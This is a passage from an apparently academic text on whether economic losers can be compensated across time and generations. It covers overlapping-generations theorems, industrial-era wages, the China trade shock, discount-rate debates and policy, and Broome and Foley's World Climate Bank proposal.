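The arguments from random luck, portfolios and insurance do not settle whether growth could guarantee the long-run gains that Hicks thought probable. Xu and Yoshihara address this question with a theorem about an overlapping generations model. Each generation is one person who lives for two periods, working when young and living on savings when old, so one young person and one old person are alive in every period. The economy produces two goods, which people can either consume or save as materials for the next period's production. A young person can produce goods by working alone, or can produce more by combining labour with the goods that the old person has saved.

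An allocation rule, such as a competitive market, decides who gets what in each period. Xu and Yoshihara have the rule work one period at a time, without knowledge of the future, because they think real governments make policy this way. They then let technology improve. Neither what the economy can produce nor what a young person can produce alone ever shrinks from one period to the next, and the economy eventually settles at a level above its starting point.

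They turn Hicks's claim into an axiom, a condition that a rule must satisfy in every such growing economy. Once growth has ended, the young person must be at least as well off as the first young person was, and the old person at least as well off as the first old person. The axiom allows any amount of loss before then and does not require repaying the original losers, who are long dead by the time growth ends.

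They add two further conditions. Weak Pareto efficiency requires that no rearrangement of consumption among a limited number of generations could make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Individual rationality requires that nobody does worse by taking part in the economy than by staying out of it. A young person must get at least as much welfare as they could produce alone, and an old person at least as much as they would get from consuming their own savings. A competitive market satisfies both conditions.

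Xu and Yoshihara prove that no rule can satisfy all three conditions. The following sketch of their proof uses cloth and grain as the goods and rounds off some small terms. A complete set is 2 units of cloth and 1 of grain for a young person, and 1 unit of cloth and 2 of grain for an old person. Extra cloth is useless without more grain, and vice versa. At the start there is 1 unit of each good to consume. If the young person takes two-thirds of the cloth and one-third of the grain, and the old person takes the rest, each has a third of a complete set.

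Technology then doubles the output of cloth, while the output of grain hardly changes. A young person working alone could now make 0.8 units of cloth and 0.4 of grain, which is 0.4 of a set. Individual rationality requires that they get at least that much, so they must receive at least 0.4 units of grain. That leaves the old person at most 0.6 units, enough for 0.3 of a set. Old people are now worse off than the first old person, who had a third of a set, although the economy produces twice as much cloth and no less grain.

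A rule could avoid this by giving the first old person no more than 0.3 of a set. But the same economy might have doubled its grain output instead. Then the old person's savings would entitle them to 0.4 of a set, and the young person would be left with at most 0.3. A rule applied without knowing which future is coming would therefore have to limit both people to 0.3 at the start, which would be wasteful because both could have had a third.

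The theorem is narrower than some of Xu and Yoshihara's summaries of it. They write that technological progress in a market "unavoidably leaves some individuals behind", but they prove only that no efficient and individually rational rule can prevent this in every possible growing economy. That is consistent with many economies growing without leaving anyone behind. They acknowledge that a rule could meet all three conditions if only one path of growth were possible, though they find that implausible. The theorem also doesn't refute Hicks's claim that almost everyone will probably gain, because he did not claim that everyone gains in every case. Corden's version is harder to defend if we read it as a guarantee.

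In an earlier paper with the same title, Xu and Yoshihara (2019) showed that the result also holds for a fixed group of people who live through the whole period of growth. Each person's stock of goods never shrinks and ends up larger than at the start, and the economy can produce more. Even so, no efficient and individually rational rule can guarantee that everyone ends up at least as well off as they began. A person can own more of everything and still lose if the goods they mainly sell become cheap relative to the goods they want to buy. The hand-loom weavers had roughly this problem, because they sold their skill at weaving and the power loom made cloth cheap relative to food.

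Xu and Yoshihara suggest redistribution as a solution. Since the economy has grown, there are enough goods to bring every young and old person up to the level of their predecessors, and a government could do this by combining the market with transfers. But some people would then have less than they could have got by staying out of the economy, which violates individual rationality. The guarantee is therefore possible if some people pay compensation, which they may not want to do.

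### Losses that later gains cannot repair

The economist George DeMartino rejects the assumption, shared by every version of the claim so far, that enough later gains will cancel a loss. In *Harming Irreparably*, he distinguishes two defences of the Kaldor-Hicks test. The first, which he names after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, accepts that some people will lose for good but holds that the total gain is worth it. The second, which he names after Pareto and finds more persuasive, holds that a long series of reforms leaves everyone ahead, so reasonable people would consent to the whole series in advance.

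He quotes the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey to support the second defence. She asks whether we would rather be born into a society that forbade every innovation that hurt anybody and stayed at an income of $3 a day, or into one that allowed innovation, perhaps with a safety net like Norway's, and reached $137 a day. Most people would choose the second society. But someone who did not know when they would be born might also ask how likely they were to live while that society was still poor, or to be someone whose trade disappeared.

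DeMartino's main objection is that the second defence works only if every harm has a price. Economists usually assume that enough of one good can always fully make up for the loss of another. He thinks this is false for many losses, such as death, injury, shame, loss of community and the destruction of a way of life. A father whose child dies because the price of a medicine has risen would not be indifferent between having the child back and a large payment. Losing a job can also damage health, skills, confidence and family life, and DeMartino doubts that cheaper goods make up for this. An apology or public recognition sometimes helps a victim more than money does, and some harms cannot be repaired.

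An economist could reply that the compensation test, taken literally, already deals with such cases. If no sum would restore someone's earlier level of welfare, the winners cannot compensate them, and the change fails. This reading keeps the test consistent but makes it very hard to pass, because almost any large dam, railway or factory system will kill or ruin somebody. In practice economists avoid the problem by valuing small risks before anyone knows who the victims will be. That method depends on the risks being small and widely spread, which are the same conditions that the town of 1,000 people had to meet.

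DeMartino argues that recent history does not meet them either. In the United States, investors and high earners gained from trade liberalisation and were also the main winners from financial liberalisation and tax reform. Most displaced workers did not find jobs elsewhere that paid as well. He also rejects the reply that later generations will benefit, quoting the philosopher Robert Nozick's remark that "Utopia is where our grandchildren are to live." The reply may be true, but it abandons the promise that the losers themselves will gain and returns to the first defence.

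### British wages during industrialisation

The British Industrial Revolution is the natural test of the long-run claim, because it was a long series of productive changes with little compensation. Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that output per worker grew in the first half of the nineteenth century while real wages stagnated. According to figures quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019), output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent, or about 0.2 per cent a year. At that rate, pay rises by only about 8 per cent over a working life of forty years.

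Most of the gap opened after 1800. In the abstract of *Capital accumulation, technological change, and the distribution of income*, Allen reports that output per worker rose 37 per cent between 1800 and 1840, while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. The share of national income going to profits rose, and the shares going to labour and land fell. After the middle of the century, wages began to grow in line with productivity. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, Allen (2021) dates the wage stagnation from 1770 to 1840. He adds that wages became more unequal in that period, so some workers did worse than the flat average suggests.

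Later work has changed the explanation more than the basic pattern. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, used more recent data and also found that output per worker grew faster than the buying power of earnings. But labour's share of national income changed little, which contradicts Allen's account of a shift towards profits. Crafts reconciles the two findings by showing that wages kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced, such as cloth, but fell behind when measured against the prices of what they bought. The choice between these explanations matters little for the long-run claim, because either way most workers waited decades to live noticeably better.

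The recovery in average wages also doesn't show that the losers gained, because an average can rise when low-paid workers die. Suppose a trade consists of two weavers earning 99 pence a week and eight other workers earning 150. When the weavers die and two young people take jobs at 150, the average wage rises by 7 per cent, though nobody's pay has gone up. Something like this probably happened to the hand-loom weavers. The country's wages recovered, and some younger weavers may have found better work, but for the older ones the recovery came too late. Wage records alone cannot show whether a slower introduction of the power loom would have spared them.

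The weavers are therefore a counterexample to Corden's claim that "everyone" gains in the long run, and they fit poorly with Hicks's claim that "almost all" do. Hicks could answer that the weavers were a small part of the population and that most of their descendants gained. Both points are fair, but the descendants are different people from the weavers who lost.

### American regions exposed to Chinese imports

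Chinese exports to the United States grew rapidly after 1990, and faster still after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. American consumers each gained a little from cheaper goods, while places that made furniture, clothing, toys and similar products bore the losses. VoxEU's *The case for free trade* concedes that opening to trade may have hurt workers more, and for longer, than economists used to think.

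The best-known evidence comes from *The China Syndrome* (2013), in which David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 American local labour markets according to how much Chinese competition their industries faced. Between 1990 and 2007 the more exposed places had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment over the period to Chinese imports. Because the method compares places with one another, it shows how far exposed regions fell behind the rest, but cannot by itself show whether they were poorer than they would have been without the trade.

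*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) followed the same regions for longer. It found that the growth in import competition levelled off around 2010, but that employment rates and income per person in exposed regions were still depressed in 2019. Most of the people who lost manufacturing jobs did not move away. Even with generous estimates of what consumers gained from cheaper goods, the paper found that average real income had fallen in a substantial share of local areas. This comes closer to the comparison that the long-run claim requires, and those areas had not gained after nearly twenty years.

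*Places versus People* (2025), which the same three economists wrote with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, uses records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. In the exposed areas, the number of jobs more than recovered after 2010. But the new jobs were mostly in services such as health care, education, shops and restaurants, and many were poorly paid. They went mainly to immigrants and to young adults who had been too young to work when the imports arrived. Few former factory workers moved into these jobs. Many of these workers stayed employed in the same area as they aged, and on the whole they did not fully regain their lost earnings.

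## Discounting as a compensation test between generations

The Americans who lost their factory jobs lived alongside the people who gained from cheaper imports, so a government could have taxed the winners to pay the losers. When a project's benefits arrive a century after its costs, no government can tax the winners and pay the losers in the same year. Economists judge such projects by discounting, which converts future sums to their present value at a yearly rate. If that rate is the return people can earn on invested capital, discounting is a compensation test between winners and losers who live at different times.

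### The present-value formula

Let Bₜ and Cₜ be a project's benefits and costs in year t, and let r be the discount rate. Then:

net present value = the sum, over all years t, of (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

A project passes if the total is above zero. The project that costs 100 now and pays 1,000 in a century has only two terms, −100 and 1,000 / (1 + r)¹⁰⁰. At 2 per cent the 1,000 is worth about 138 today, so the project passes by 38. At 3 per cent it is worth about 52, so the project fails by 48. If the project also needed repairs costing 20 in year 50, they would add a third term and, at 2 per cent, cut the surplus to about 31.

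The compensation could work like a loan in which a lender gives the present generation its 100 back and collects the debt, with interest, from people living a century later. At 2 per cent the debt grows to 724. The later people can pay it out of their 1,000 and keep 276, so the winners compensate the losers in full and are still ahead. At 3 per cent the debt grows to 1,922, and the later people fall 922 short. Full compensation is possible only up to about 2.33 per cent, the rate at which 100 grows to 1,000 in a hundred years. Whether anyone could arrange such a loan is a separate question.

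The formula also applies when the benefit comes first. Suppose a project gives people alive today 100 and costs people a century later 1,000. At 3 per cent, the present winners could compensate the later losers by investing 52 now, and would keep 48. At 2 per cent they would need to invest 138, which is more than they gained.

Invested at 3 per cent for a century, the 100 would give later people 1,922, almost twice what they would get from the original project. Refusing the project at 3 per cent is therefore compatible with concern for them, even though it would give them ten times what it costs. The return on capital is the project's opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that society gives up by spending the money this way.

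### The dominance argument

Samida and Weisbach (2007), in *Paretian Intergenerational Discounting*, argue that anyone who accepts the Pareto rule has to discount for the opportunity cost of capital. They imagine a project that spends $1 million today to give people $100 million in a hundred years. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the present generation could instead invest about $760,000, which would grow to the same $100 million, and keep the other $240,000. Or it could invest the whole million, and later people would receive about $131 million. Either way, one generation is better off than under the project and the other is no worse off. They add that later people, if we could ask them, would prefer the investment.

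They apply the same reasoning to projects that pass the test but seem unfair. Suppose a project gives a rich present generation $100 and costs a poorer later generation $90, both in present value, and the present generation already plans to leave $1,000 to its successors. The present generation should carry out the project and raise the legacy to between $1,090 and $1,100, which makes both generations better off. The two generations don't need to bargain, because the present one controls both the project and the legacy. However generous it is, it has no reason to waste resources.

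A common objection is that discounting treats later people as less important. Samida and Weisbach reply that they discount sums of money and give everyone's wellbeing the same weight, whenever they live. They adapt an example from the legal scholar Richard Revesz, in which two generations live for fifty years each, one after the other, and share 100 units of resources. If capital earns 3 per cent, an equal split would leave the later generation with far more, because its 50 units will have grown to about 220 by the time it is born. Giving 80 to the earlier generation and 20 to the later one would leave them with roughly equal amounts to consume.

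Some goods do not grow like this. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people's enjoyment of a stretch of countryside should not count for less because it comes later. The philosopher John Broome agreed about the countryside but accepted discounting for most goods, because productive capital makes them cheaper over time, whereas waiting does not produce more countryside. Samida and Weisbach think analysts can account for this through prices. Suppose the 1,000 is the value of a wood at today's prices, and woods become 1 per cent more expensive each year relative to other goods. In a century the wood will be worth about 2,705, and its present value at 3 per cent is 141 rather than 52. The project now passes, even though the discount rate is the same.

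Samida and Weisbach also use "Pareto" in a weaker sense than usual. They compare whole generations and accept that some people within a generation may lose. By that standard, the hand-loom weavers' losses would not count against the power loom if others in their generation gained more.

### If nobody invests the money

The dominance argument compares the project with an investment that later people eventually receive, but refusing the project does not ensure that anyone makes that investment. If the present generation spends the 100 on itself, later people get nothing instead of 1,000. At 3 per cent the refusal passes the compensation test even then, because the present generation could have invested 52 for later people and kept the other 48. The dilemma about paid and unpaid compensation therefore arises again, with the unborn as the losers.

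The economist Robert Lind made a related objection, which Samida and Weisbach quote. He imagined a project that moves resources to people 200 years from now at a return of zero, while other investments earn 10 per cent. Those investments would do far more for the same people if every generation in between kept reinvesting the money, but Lind argued that nobody knows how to ensure that. William Cline similarly wrote that discounting at today's return on capital over very long periods "promises something that cannot be delivered".

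Samida and Weisbach reply that the generations in between can ruin any project. If we save petroleum for people 200 years from now, our grandchildren may burn it, and if we cut carbon emissions, they may raise them again. Unless some kinds of transfer are safer than others, we should still choose the one with the highest return. They think some transfers probably are safer, but they want critics to show this project by project. They also doubt that we should restrict our successors' choices, since those successors may have better ethical ideas than we do.

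The reply is fair, but differences in safety can be large enough to matter. Suppose the present generation invests 100 at 3 per cent, and four generations manage the fund in turn. If each spends a tenth of it, the last people receive about 1,260, still more than the project would have given them. If each spends a fifth, they receive about 790. The project does better whenever each generation spends more than about 15 per cent of the fund, provided that the project survives intact. A tunnel might well survive, because using it hardly depletes it, whereas any government short of money can raid a fund.

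The reply also leaves open whether anyone would set the money aside. A department that turns down a project has no duty to invest the savings for people a century away. The money may pay for tax cuts or other spending, and households may invest only part of what they receive. At 3 per cent, the refusal makes later people better off only if at least 52 of the 100 goes into investments that they eventually inherit. Samida and Weisbach's best evidence that this could happen is that each generation already leaves an enormous legacy, which it can raise or lower. But to rely on the argument, we would need to know that people leave more when a government refuses such a project.

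Offsetting payments are least likely when the future beneficiaries live in another country. Suppose the United States could spend $100 on cutting its emissions and so provide poor foreigners in the future with a benefit worth $90 in present value. Samida and Weisbach say that a gift of $90 would be better, and that a country unwilling to give $90 directly has no reason to spend $100 to deliver the same benefit. They also cite an estimate that American aid spending implies valuing the average foreigner at 16 per cent of an American, and people in the poorest countries at as little as 0.05 per cent. They admit that someone who gives foreigners equal weight might have a valid argument for the project, and call this the most difficult case for their view.

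### When the return is uncertain

Over long periods, a small difference in the discount rate can have absurd effects. The economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at twenty-one because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. Samida and Weisbach answer that such examples rely on rates no economy could sustain. A penny invested at 5 per cent in Cleopatra's time would by now have grown to more than 10⁴⁰ pounds. No investment can grow faster than the economy forever, so they cap the long-run discount rate at the economy's expected growth rate.

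This limit could reverse the result for the example project. The project passes if the economy grows at 2 per cent a year and a century is long enough for the limit to apply, but fails if capital keeps earning 3 per cent for the whole century. Samida and Weisbach do not say when the long run begins, and they treat the choice of rate as a technical question.

Martin Weitzman included the uncertainty about the discount rate in his calculation. Long, Zerbe and Davis, in *The Social Discount Rate as a Function of Individuals' Time Preferences*, describe how he asked 2,160 economists which rate they would use. Their answers averaged about 4 per cent but varied widely. He proposed calculating the present value at each economist's rate and averaging the results. When benefits are distant, low rates produce by far the largest present values, so they dominate the average. He concluded that governments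 should use about 4 per cent for the first five years, about 2 per cent for years 26 to 75, and a rate close to zero after 300 years.

For the example project, suppose capital will earn either 1 per cent or 4 per cent for the next century, with equal probability. The 1,000 is worth 370 today at 1 per cent and 20 at 4 per cent, for an average of 195, so the project passes easily. If capital were certain to earn 2.5 per cent, halfway between the two, the 1,000 would be worth only 85 and the project would fail.

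But averaging future sums instead of present ones gives the opposite result. An investment of 100 would grow to 270 at 1 per cent and to about 5,050 at 4 per cent, for an average of 2,660, far more than the project's 1,000. Samida and Weisbach say that discounting future sums and compounding present ones are algebraically the same, which is true if we know the rate but not if we average over several. Christian Gollier pointed out the conflict in 2004, and he and Weitzman resolved it in 2010 by adjusting the averages for risk. The investment does best when capital is productive and later people are probably rich, and it pays only 270 when they are probably poorer. The project pays 1,000 in either case, so it works as a kind of insurance.

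### Each person's own rate

So far every pound in a given year has had the same discount rate, whoever receives it. Long and colleagues argue that a strict Kaldor-Hicks test would instead discount each person's gains and losses at that person's own rate of time preference before adding them up, because people differ in how willing they are to wait and an analyst should respect their valuations.

Suppose ten people have discount rates of 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on up to 10 per cent, as in one of Long and colleagues' examples, and a project will give each of them 100 in fifty years. The most patient person values that 100 at about 61 today, and the least patient at less than 1. Together they value the project at about 157, the same total as if they all had a rate of 3.8 per cent, which is below their average rate of 5.5 per cent. This combined rate, which Long and colleagues call the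 Equity Rate, falls towards that of the most patient person as the benefits move further away.

As a result, a project can pass the compensation test even when a majority would vote against it. If the project costs 150 and the ten people split the cost equally, it passes, but only three of them value their benefit at more than their share of 15. With benefits 500 years away, Long and colleagues find that only the most patient person would vote for a project that barely passes.

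Using individual discount rates can also make the result depend on when the test is applied. In another of their examples, Bill discounts the future at 7 per cent and Martha at 1 per cent. In ten years, a project will give Bill $3 and cost Martha $2. At that point, Bill could pay Martha her $2 and keep $1. Today, however, Bill's gain is worth about $1.50 to him and Martha's loss about $1.80 to her, so he couldn't compensate her and the project fails. If an analyst rejected it, both would regret the decision ten years later, unless Bill had signed a contract to pay Martha then.

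Measuring these rates would be very hard. Long and colleagues cite a survey of dozens of studies whose estimates ran from minus 6 per cent a year to infinity, with a median of 24 per cent. Those estimates probably reflected both impatience and doubts about whether the money would arrive. A government that used only the rates of its most patient citizens would also choose projects that returned less than ordinary investments, and those citizens would regret the choice. Long and colleagues therefore recommend using the higher of the Equity Rate and the opportunity cost of capital. They cite an estimate of 6 to 8 per cent for the opportunity cost.

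Impatience matters much less between generations, because nobody in the example project waits a century for the 1,000. Long and colleagues use a person's own rate only for the years after that person becomes an adult. Before then, they treat a future beneficiary as a borrower who owes the present generation what it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. If the project harms later people, they ask how much the present generation would have to invest now to compensate them. So even this stricter version of the test discounts at the return on capital when the generations do not overlap. At 6 to 8 per cent, the 1,000 is worth between about 0.5 and 3 today, so the example project fails by a wide margin.

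### The judgement built into the rate

The compensation test ignores who is rich and who is poor in a single year, and it treats generations a century apart in a similar way. If incomes grow at 2 per cent a year and we measure total wellbeing by adding up the logarithms of incomes, an extra pound adds about a seventh as much to the wellbeing of people a century from now as to ours. A gain of £1,000 to them is then worth as much as £138 to us, which is also its value when discounted at 2 per cent. Discounting at 3 per cent gives £52, as if each later person's wellbeing counted for only 38 per cent as much as ours.

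Samida and Weisbach would say that this misreads the 3 per cent rate, which measures what later people could have gained from an investment. They are right if someone makes the investment. If nobody does, the rate has the same effect as giving a low weight to later people's wellbeing, and users of the test have adopted that weight without discussing it.

Jean-François Mertens and Anna Rubinchik (2012), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Discount Rate for Policy Analysis*, started with a distributional judgement and derived the discount rate from it. They used relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's wellbeing so that the worst available outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1, and adds up the results. They found that in a steadily growing economy this implies a discount rate equal to the growth rate of real income per person, or about 2 per cent. At that rate, a loss of 1 per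 cent of income counts the same whichever generation bears it, and the example project would pass. Their way of comparing people is explicit, so critics can examine it and may reject it.

### What governments prescribe

Governments have to choose a discount rate, and their choices have changed a good deal in the last three years. In the United States, the White House's Circular A-4 sets out how federal agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version prescribes 7 per cent for effects on investment and 3 per cent for effects on consumption. It also allows agencies to add a calculation at a lower but positive rate when a rule has important effects on later generations.

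In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both rates with a single rate of 2 per cent. According to Xie, in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the draft had proposed 1.7 per cent, and the final text kept a recommendation that agencies could weight costs and benefits by who receives them. In *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, one of the government's peer reviewers recalled that most of them thought the changes to the discount rate and to distributional analysis were ill-advised. Another reviewer, Cordes (2026), thought a revision was justified, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

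The 2023 Circular A-4 took effect on 1 March 2024 for proposed rules and 1 January 2025 for most final ones, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). At the end of January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which revoked the 2023 text and reinstated the 2003 one, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The Environmental Protection Agency has since told its staff to use discount rates that follow the order.

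Britain has moved in the other direction. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), last updated on 28 October 2026, is the manual that government departments must follow when proposing significant public spending. Until 2003 the Treasury based its discount rate on the opportunity cost of capital. It then switched to a rate based mainly on how much richer it expected people to become, using the Ramsey rule. Until October 2026, the rate was 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years, 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. For very long-term projects, analysts also ran a second calculation with no allowance for pure impatience.

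Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, recommended a starting rate of 3 per cent, made up of 2 per cent for a risk-free benefit and 1 per cent for the risk that a typical project's benefits shrink when the economy does. The 2 per cent comes from several sources, including the Ramsey rule and the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, which was around 2 per cent in June 2026. The opportunity-cost approach and the approach Britain had adopted in its place thus produced nearly the same number. The recommended rate would fall to 2.5 per cent after 30 years and to 2.25 per cent after 75. For projects that pay most in a disaster, such as preparations for a pandemic, Freeman and Groom recommended rates 1.5 percentage points lower.

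The Treasury adopted the 3 per cent headline rate in autumn 2026. University of York (2026), Freeman's employer, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and that they will review the rate every five years. The table shows how much the example project's 1,000 is worth today under each set of rates. The project passes if that value is above 100.

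| Rule | Rate | Value today of 1,000 in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Circular A-4, 2003 text | 7% | 1 |
| Circular A-4, 2003 text | 3% | 52 |
| Circular A-4, 2023 text (revoked) | 2% | 138 |
| HM Treasury, until October 2026 | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | 51 |
| Freeman and Groom, ordinary project | 3%, falling to 2.25% | 78 |
| Freeman and Groom, disaster insurance | 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | 339 |

Risk alone could determine whether the project passes under Freeman and Groom's schedule. If the 1,000 were certain to arrive, we would leave out the 1 per cent for risk, so it would be worth about 207 today and the project would pass. If it depended on the state of the economy, as the benefits of most projects do, it would be worth 78 and the project would fail.

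Freeman and Groom wanted people to discuss fairness between generations separately, rather than let a discount rate settle it. They recommended dropping the second calculation for very long-term projects and using a single rate for each combination of risk and time. To inform the discussion of fairness, departments would publish the undiscounted costs and benefits of such projects year by year. For effects more than 125 years away, Freeman and Groom recommended analysing the effects on people's welfare directly instead of using the standard rates.

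## Can later generations pay earlier ones?

A government can use a discount rate to work out whether people a century from now could afford to repay the people who fund a project today, but it also needs a way to make the payment. Compensation for present losers has to come from goods that exist now, because future goods can't be sent back in time. Later people can still bear the cost, because generations overlap and each one can repay the one before it.

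### A chain of overlapping lives

Suppose a project costs an old person, P, 10 and will bring a gain of 40 to R, who is not yet born. P will die before R can pay anything, but a third person, Q, is young now and will be old when R is working. Q pays P 10 today, which covers P's loss. A generation later, R pays Q 15 and keeps the other 25.

The extra 5 is interest at 50 per cent per generation, or about 1.4 per cent a year over thirty years. Q needs it because Q could have invested the 10 elsewhere. If the interest matches what Q would have earned, Q neither gains nor loses. R would owe more at a higher rate, but could still repay Q in full at any rate up to 300 per cent per generation, or about 4.7 per cent a year.

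*A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley, 2016) describes the same arrangement with three generations, but the chain can be longer. Suppose savings earn 2 per cent a year and a new generation takes over every 25 years. For the project that costs people today 100 and pays 1,000 in a century, today's young people give the losers 100. When those young people are old, the next generation pays them 164, and the payments after that are 269 and 442. The people who receive the 1,000 pay 724 to the generation before them and keep 276. A single loan lasting a century would produce the same totals, but here every payment passes between people who are alive at the same time.

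If incomes also grow at 2 per cent a year, each payment takes the same share of income as the first. If incomes grow more slowly, each generation has to hand over a larger share than the last. Each generation also has to trust the next to pay. If the young people of fifty years from now refused to pay the 269, the loss would fall on the people who had paid 164, since today's losers would already have received their 100.

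Markets already allow such payments for things that people can own. Someone who plants oaks that will take 150 years to mature can sell the young trees to a younger person, who expects to resell them to someone younger still. The planter receives some of the timber's value long before anyone fells a tree. Each buyer has to guess what the next will pay, so the planter's price may not match what the final users want. Nobody can sell a stable climate this way, so governments would have to arrange the payments for it.

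### Debt, taxes and investment

A government could raise pensions, as Broome and Foley suggest. Q would pay higher contributions to P now and collect a higher pension from R later. Or the government could sell Q a bond for 10, use the money to cut P's taxes, and tax R a generation later to redeem the bond for 15. Q has to pay into the pension, but people buy bonds only if they find the interest attractive. Samida and Weisbach also recommend deficits or lower taxes when a project would otherwise take from present people to help richer successors.

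A debt to Q can make R pay P if the loan replaces an investment that would have benefited R. Suppose Q would otherwise have spent the 10 on a machine and sold it to R a generation later for 15. R hands Q 15 in either case, but without the bond R would have got a machine for it. The repayment itself only moves money between people alive at the time, and R's real loss is the missing machine. Bernstein (2016), in *No Justice in Climate Policy?*, reports that Broome makes a similar point about "borrowing from the future". Future governments will inherit the debts, but other people living then will inherit the bonds.

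A government can also skip the financial step and change what it builds. Suppose a country produces 100 a year, consumes 75 and invests 25 in roads, ships and factories. It can pay for a new project costing 10 by cutting its other investment to 15. Present people still consume 75, and later people get the project instead of some roads. Later people gain if the project is worth more to them than those roads would have been.

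All these methods are limited by what living people can produce or draw down. The country in this example could spend up to 25 on the project without reducing consumption, although its roads and factories would then wear out. It could spend more by using up timber or oil it would otherwise have left in place. Beyond that, some living people would have to consume less, however large the later gain was. If R's gain were 40,000 instead of 40, R could promise P far more, but the larger promise would not increase the food available for P to eat.

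In the 1820s, Britain could have borrowed to help the hand-loom weavers, and the richer taxpayers of the 1850s could have borne the final cost by repaying the debt. An extra 60 old pence a week for 240,000 weavers would have cost about £3 million a year, much less than the government had borrowed each year to fight Napoleon. But the weavers' food would still have come from that decade's harvests, so other people at the time would have had to eat less, import more or build fewer mills.

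### Climate policy without sacrifice

Climate change is the main case in which economists and philosophers have proposed such payments. People who burn fossil fuels harm others and usually pay nothing for it, so they burn more than they would if they bore the whole cost. Broome and Foley conclude that governments could correct this without a sacrifice by anyone in any generation. People who would benefit from lower emissions could pay those who would have to cut their emissions and still be better off.

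Two islands illustrate the difficulty of compensating earlier generations. Factories on Windward Island send smog to Leeward Island. The Leeward Islanders would gladly pay for cleaner air, but the wind is too strong for them to send anything back. If the Windward Islanders also regularly float gifts downwind, however, they can cut the smog a little and keep a few of the gifts as compensation, leaving both islands better off. Present people resemble the Windward Islanders because they leave later people cities, roads and unused natural resources as well as carbon dioxide.

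This argument works only if the present generation leaves behind things it could have kept. Broome and Foley think it does, since most people with wealth leave some to their heirs although they could spend it all by buying an annuity. Even if present people were entirely selfish, the chain through Q would still be available.

The plan combines a carbon price with compensation. The price would reduce fossil fuel use but hurt consumers, energy producers and the owners of coal, oil and gas. According to Bernstein, Broome does not expect the revenue to cover all the compensation, so governments would have to borrow. Broome and Foley therefore propose a World Climate Bank, which would sell bonds to pay for green investment and compensate people who would otherwise lose. The extra borrowing would raise interest rates around the world, which would help discourage ordinary investment and free resources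 for the plan.

A bank that issues very long-term bonds needs buyers who trust it. Broome and Foley want governments to hold the bonds as international reserves, much as they hold the reserve assets that the International Monetary Fund creates. Governments would also irreversibly commit a share of their revenue from carbon taxes and other sources to the bank, and later governments would have to honour these commitments.

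Broome and Foley accept that the outcome would be better than under compensation if present people gave up some consumption, as Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus concluded they should in well-known studies of climate policy. They prefer compensation because decades of negotiations have convinced them that governments will not agree to a sacrifice. They also say that present emitters have no right to payment. If someone harms you every day and stops when you pay a fee, both of you are better off, but the arrangement is still unjust.

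### Objections to the plan

Kelleher (2015), in *Is There a Sacrifice-Free Solution to Climate Change?*, examined an earlier version of Broome's argument and found that it rests on a particular way of measuring harm. In Kelleher's example, Tyler smokes five cigarettes a day in an office he shares with Brittany. He would give up the first for $4, and she would pay up to $10 for that, so they can make a deal that helps one of them and harms neither. They keep making deals until they reach the fourth cigarette, for which he wants $7 and she would pay only $5. Tyler still smokes two cigarettes a day, and economists would call this efficient.

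A deal is always possible before that point because the example measures the harm by what Brittany would pay. If we measured it instead by the years of life she loses, the smoke might do more harm than good even if she could not afford Tyler's price. Only a sacrifice by Tyler would then stop it. Kelleher concludes that economics guarantees a solution without sacrifice only for the part of the climate problem that the victims would pay to remove. Broome himself doubts that money can measure losses such as damage to the beauty of the Earth.

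Kelleher's other main objection is that climate policy affects which people are born, so the people who would be born without the policy would not pay for it, because under it they would never exist. Kelleher thinks this may also rescue the conclusion, because if a person who is never born is not worse off for it, the present generation can cut emissions and compensate itself without making anybody worse off. In practice, this still depends on whether the payments are feasible, which Kelleher leaves to economists.

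The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Bernstein quotes, objects to the payments themselves. Broome had written that the victims of emissions would in effect bribe the emitters, and Gardiner replied that unborn people cannot offer a bribe. He argued that present people would be taking the money in their name, which would be theft if later people would not endorse the deal, and extortion if they would endorse it only because of the threat to their climate. Bernstein answers that we cannot call something theft until we know what each generation is entitled to, which depends on how much each ought to save for the next. This is a fair answer to the charge of theft, but later people still have no chance to refuse the payment.

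Bernstein worries that the compensation would include payments to the owners of immense reserves of coal, oil and gas. Present people may also do new damage if they compensate themselves by using more non-renewable natural resources. Bernstein still thinks a suitably designed bank could be just, partly because Broome and Foley want most of the gains to go to the poor and to people who have emitted little.

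In *A World Climate Bank*, a response to the proposal, Arrhenius asks why existing governments could not buy out the fossil fuel companies themselves. They could do it more cheaply than a bank because they can threaten to nationalise the companies or pass laws against them. But the lower payments would leave some owners worse off than if nothing had changed, so the plan would no longer be free of sacrifice.

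### The Lump Sum Redistribution Authority

Economists were calculating payments between generations well before these climate proposals. In the 1980s Alan Auerbach and Laurence Kotlikoff built an overlapping generations model of the American economy to study tax reform. Replacing an income tax with a consumption tax, for example, may help younger people but hurts retired people, who have already paid tax on the income they saved and now pay again when they spend it. To find out whether a reform did more than transfer money from old to young, Auerbach and Kotlikoff added an imaginary agency to the model, the Lump Sum Redistribution Authority.

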